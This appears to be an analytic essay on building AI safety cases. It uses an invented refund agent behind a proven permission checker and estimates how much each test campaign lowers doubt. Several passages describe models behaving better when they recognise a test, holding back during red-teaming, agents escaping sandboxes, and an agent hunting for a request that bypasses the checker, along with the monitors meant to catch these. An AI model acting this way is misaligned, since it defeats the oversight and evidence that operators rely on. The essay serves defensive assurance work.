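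Herd and colleagues also treat an assumption as a condition on the claim it supports. The claim about the key-value store would read "the store returns correct values, given that the disks behave like the model" until somebody supplied an opinion about the disks. The calculation then combines the confidence in the claim if the assumption is true with the confidence if it is false. It also marks the assumption as used, so that nobody subtracts the same doubt again higher in the argument. This suits proofs well, because people easily forget a proof's conditions once a claim is labelled "verified".

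The counts can still mislead. If an assessor entered a million fuzzing runs that never reached the relevant code, the uncertainty would fall almost to zero although nobody had learned anything about that code.

### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It expects the rigour of aviation or nuclear power to be hard to match, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity.

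Several of the guidelines are about testing assumptions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes advice to red-team the sandboxes (the isolated environments where models train) and the infrastructure and network defences around them. After a safety analysis, the attackers should include saved versions of the model from the same training run. OpenAI also wants developers to attack every service the model could access, such as an internet cache. A team could easily leave a cache off its list of assumptions because it looks like storage rather than a connection to the outside.

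Other guidelines protect the evidence. Developers should keep transcripts of what agents did in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can rely on them. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, since a model might behave better during a test than afterwards. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or grade other models. People writing a safety case could then tell which evidence to discard.

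In 2026, several AI test environments failed to isolate the agents inside them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should not be able to reach. It has also added layers of protection, such as monitoring. As with the legs of a safety case, an extra layer helps only if it can still work when the sandbox fails.

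The September guidelines cover reinforcement-learning runs, not the use of a finished model. But an agent in everyday use also depends on barriers between it and the outside world, and a developer may have proved one of those barriers correct.

### An invented case: a proven permission checker

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to help its employees with customer refunds. The agent can look up orders, send messages and issue refunds, but only by sending a request to a permission checker. The checker compares the request with a written policy and either passes it to the right tool or rejects it. This example and all its numbers are invented.

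The developers have proved that the checker forwards a request only if the policy permits it for the employee named in the request. The stronger claim in the safety case is that the agent cannot do anything the company wants to forbid. Inferring that claim from the theorem requires at least six assumptions.

| Assumption | Owner | Test that could refute it | Change that makes the test stale |
|---|---|---|---|
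| Policy: it forbids everything the company wants to forbid | Head of customer service | People who have not seen the policy write requests that it should refuse | A new tool, product or company rule |
| Bypass: no route to a tool avoids the checker | Infrastructure team | A red team with full control of the agent's machine tries to reach the tools | A new tool, network rule or stored password |
| Parsing: the checker and the tool read a request the same way | Integration team | A fuzzer sends the same requests to both and compares their readings | A new version of either program |
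| Tool behaviour: each tool does only what its description says | The tool's maker | Testers record everything the tool does in a copy of the system | Any update from the maker |
| Identity: the employee named in the request is the real one | Login team | Testers reuse old requests and swap names between sessions | A change to logins or sessions |
| Toolchain: the prover, compiler and build script work | Verification team | Testers submit false theorems and compare two compilers | A new version of any of these tools |

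The list leaves out the operating system and the hardware to keep the example short.

The parsing assumption could fail on a refund request for "1,000" euros if the checker reads the comma as a decimal point and the payment tool reads it as a thousands separator. The checker would then approve a refund of 1 euro and the payment tool would pay 1,000 euros, even though each program works as its developers intended and the theorem is still true.

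Each assumption needs an owner because the verification team will not hear about most of the changes in the last column. The head of customer service might approve a new kind of refund without knowing that anyone had tested the old policy. OpenAI's guidelines similarly say that the senior managers responsible for a training run should answer for its safety case, and that their performance reviews should take it into account, according to IT之家.

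### What a clean campaign is worth

Let p be the probability that an assumption is false, and d the probability that a test campaign would reveal this if it were. Assume also that the campaign never reports a fault when the assumption is true. A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the assumption is true, which has probability 1 − p, or it is false and the campaign misses this, which has probability p(1 − d). Therefore

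P(assumption false, given a clean campaign) = p(1 − d) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − d)] = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that some route bypasses the checker. A red team with full control of the agent's machine might have an 80% chance of finding it, so a clean result would lower the chance that a bypass exists to about 1%. A red team that can only type instructions to the agent might have a 20% chance of finding it, so a clean result would lower that chance only to about 4%. Both teams would report that they found no bypass, so the safety case has to describe how each team searched.

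For the toolchain, p might be 0.005 and d 0.5. A campaign that finds no flaws then leaves a risk of about 0.0025. Even a perfect toolchain test could remove only 0.005, half of what the weaker red team removes.

Subtracting the new doubt from the old one gives the reduction:

reduction = pd(1 − p) / (1 − pd)

If p is small, this is close to p × d, which is also the chance that the campaign finds a fault. A team can therefore rank its campaigns roughly by p × d divided by the effort each one takes. The next table uses the exact formula and measures effort in person-days.

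| Campaign | p | d | Doubt after a clean result | Cost in days | Reduction per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.0092 |
| Policy | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 8 | 0.0048 |
| Bypass, full control | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.0040 |
| Identity | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.0030 |
| Tool behaviour | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 12 | 0.0024 |
| Toolchain | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 5 | 0.0005 |

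The six doubts initially add up to 0.255. In 25 days, the company can run the first four campaigns, and if all come back clean, the total falls to about 0.138. If it spent the same 25 days on the toolchain, the total could not fall below 0.250. Running the last two campaigns would take another 17 days and bring the total to about 0.106.

The sum is a cautious limit, but a doubt of one in ten is still far too high for an agent that could empty the company's bank account. The company would have to change the system as well as test it, for example by capping the agent's daily refunds.

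The ranking needs adjusting when assumptions interact. Barrett and colleagues point out that one investigation may settle two defeaters. If the red team on the agent's machine might also find a way to impersonate an employee, the company should add the two reductions before dividing by the cost. If some assumptions are much more likely than others to cause harm when false, it should also multiply each reduction by the chance of that harm.

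If a campaign finds a fault, the formula no longer applies. After the repair, the company has to choose a new value for p and run the campaign again. The new value shouldn't be zero, because a network with one forgotten route may well have another.

### Measuring how good the tests are

The most obvious objection is that p and d are guesses. In a review that Barrett and colleagues discuss, Graydon and Holloway found that some quantitative methods gave implausible results. They wanted further validation before anyone used such methods to justify putting a critical system into service.

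A ranking is less sensitive to wrong estimates than a total is. The toolchain campaign would overtake the red team only if its p were about eight times higher. But the policy campaign would fall behind the red team if it took ten days instead of eight. The company can therefore be fairly sure that the toolchain comes last, though it should treat the policy and the bypass as tied. Past experience also helps in estimating p. Fonseca and colleagues found many bugs where proven code meets other software, so it would be odd to start with less doubt about parsing than about the prover.

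The company can estimate d by planting faults. Somebody outside the red team opens 20 hidden routes around the checker in copies of the system, and the red team looks for them without knowing how many there are. If it finds 16, the estimate is 0.8. With only 20 planted routes, a 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.56 to 0.94, so the doubt after a clean campaign could be anywhere from 0.023 to 0.003. The exercise also exposes a campaign that does not work at all, for example because the fuzzer's requests never reach the tool.

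Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them. If the red team were half as good at finding real routes, d would be 0.4 and the doubt would stay at 0.031. Real faults from the past are a better measure when a team has them. For example, the fuzzer that Cai and colleagues ran on the Linux proof checker exposed seven of its 13 known bugs.

A second campaign should use different people or a different method. A red team that missed a route once will probably miss it again, so d is much lower when the same campaign is repeated. Keeping d at 0.8 both times would reduce the doubt about a bypass from 0.05 to 0.010 and then to 0.002, and the second reduction would be too large.

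### Assumptions missing from the list

A more serious objection is that the scheme assigns no effort to assumptions nobody has listed. The developers also took for granted that permissions do not change between the checker's approval and the tool's payment, but this assumption is not among the six above, so it had no p, owner or test. If a manager withdraws an employee's right to issue refunds during that interval, the tool makes a forbidden payment.

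The company should therefore set aside part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for people who search for assumptions without having seen the list. Barrett and colleagues argue that the people who write a safety case want to show that the system is safe, so they need opponents who want to show the opposite. They propose that the writers search first, then colleagues outside the team, then outsiders. One exercise is to imagine that the safety case has failed and ask why it most likely failed. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system.

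Comparing two separate searches can also show roughly how many assumptions both missed. Suppose one group lists 12 assumptions, another lists 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second group found eight of the first group's 12, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the assumptions, the total is about 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both groups overlook the same things, which is likely if they have the same training or use the same AI model.

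OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026 and described their work as "complementing our safety cases", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards. Checking four agreed claims is narrower than searching for missing assumptions, but Apollo also plans to publish the questions it could not assess, each of which could become a defeater in OpenAI's safety case. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

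### Random inputs and deliberate attackers

Many test runs without a failure can look like evidence of a very low failure rate. If a program fails at a rate f, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on f of about 3/n. Fuzzers ran lean-zip's code about 105.8 million times and found no memory errors in the application code, which would put the limit near 3 in 100 million if the runs were independent.

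That limit applies only to inputs drawn the way the fuzzers drew them, and customers' files are not drawn that way. Many fuzzers also build new inputs by altering earlier ones, so their runs are not independent samples. A safety case should therefore use a clean fuzzing campaign to lower p, with d estimated from planted faults, but not to claim a failure rate. To estimate the failure rate in normal use, the refund company would have to replay recorded requests.

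No such limit applies to an agent looking for the one request in a trillion that gets past the checker. Against such an agent, the company can't treat a false assumption as less serious just because it rarely matters in practice.

The value of d then has to come from attackers at least as capable as the agent. OpenAI's advice to use saved versions of the model in training follows this principle. The refund company could tell the agent it plans to use, and a stronger model if available, to obtain a forbidden refund. If the agent recognises the test and holds back, a clean result means little. Planted faults can help detect holding back. If a weaker model uses a planted fault and the stronger one never does, the testers should doubt that the stronger one was trying.

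The company can also monitor the assumption about bypasses while the system runs. A small program compares the payment tool's records with the checker's approvals and raises an alarm if a refund has no matching approval. This reveals a bypass whatever its cause, including a route nobody thought of. If the company holds every refund for an hour, it has time to cancel the payment. If the monitor has a nine in ten chance of catching a bypass in time, it would cut the remaining doubt from about 0.010 to 0.001.

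Monitoring adds assumptions. The payment tool's records must be complete, and somebody must react to the alarm. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants training runs to pause automatically if nobody confirms a high-priority alert within a set time. The company issuing the refunds could stop them in the same way. The monitor would also miss any forbidden refund that the policy permits by mistake, because the checker would have approved it.

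### Repeating tests after a change

A clean result loses value as the system changes. Suppose the red team has lowered the doubt about a bypass to 0.010 and the company then adds five tools, each with a 2% chance of opening a new route. The doubt becomes

1 − 0.990 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.105

That is twice as high as before the red team started. If the company instead tests every new tool with a campaign that has an 80% chance of finding a new route, and all five campaigns find none, the doubt rises only to about 0.030. Small campaigns after each change therefore keep the doubt lower here than one large campaign before launch.

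Feakins and colleagues want developers to maintain AI safety cases in this way throughout a system's life, and other researchers have started to automate the work. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slowing down if radiation passes one threshold and stopping if it passes a higher one. They propose labelling the claims in the robot's safety case. One label identifies the assumption a monitor should watch, such as one about sensor data, and another gives the estimated cost of renewing the evidence.

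If the monitor detects a violation, it marks the claim as reopened. After a software update, an analysis sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. The team then renews evidence according to the resources required and the claim's importance for safety. It can rerun less demanding proofs automatically and handle the more difficult claims manually. For the permission checker, an update to the payment tool would reopen the assumptions about parsing and tool behaviour but not the one about identity.

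So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design stage. Their software rewrites parts of the safety case when one verification tool's results change, but people still have to link a second tool's results by hand. The monitoring and the renewal of evidence remain proposals. Unreported changes are also a problem for any such system. If the payment tool runs on its maker's servers, the maker can change it without the company noticing, so the company would have to repeat some tests on a schedule.

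### Spending the effort on more proof

An alternative is to spend the whole budget on proving more of the assumptions. Proof has an advantage against attackers because it covers every input they could choose. A fuzzer might have a 70% chance of exposing a random parsing fault but only a 30% chance of exposing the subtle one that a clever agent would look for. If the fault is of the subtle kind, a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing lowers the doubt about parsing only from 0.04 to 0.028.

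Whether proof is the better choice depends largely on how much human time it takes. Suppose that proving the checker and the payment tool read every request the same way takes 60 days and lowers the doubt from 0.04 to 0.001. Proof then lowers the doubt by 0.00065 per day, compared with 0.0092 for fuzzing. If AI agents cut the work to three days of human time, the figure for proof rises to 0.013 per day, which moves it to the top of the table. Teams that decided against a proof a few years ago because it would take too long should redo the calculation.

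A failed proof attempt can also reveal faults, as it did for the CHERIoT-Ibex processor. When the code changes, a computer can recheck the proof, although a team can automate its fuzzing too.

But proof cannot remove some of the largest doubts. No theorem can show that the policy forbids everything the company wants to forbid, and the company can't prove anything about a payment tool whose source code it has never seen. If it used proof to remove every doubt about parsing, bypasses and the toolchain but tested nothing, the total would still be 0.16, compared with 0.106 if it instead tested all six assumptions and found no failures.

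The company gets the lowest total, about 0.083, by proving the assumptions about parsing and bypasses and testing the other four. Half of that total comes from the policy. The figure is slightly too low, because a proof that no route avoids the checker would rely on a model of the company's network. The company would have to add that model to its list of assumptions, with an owner and a test, and check it again whenever the network changes.
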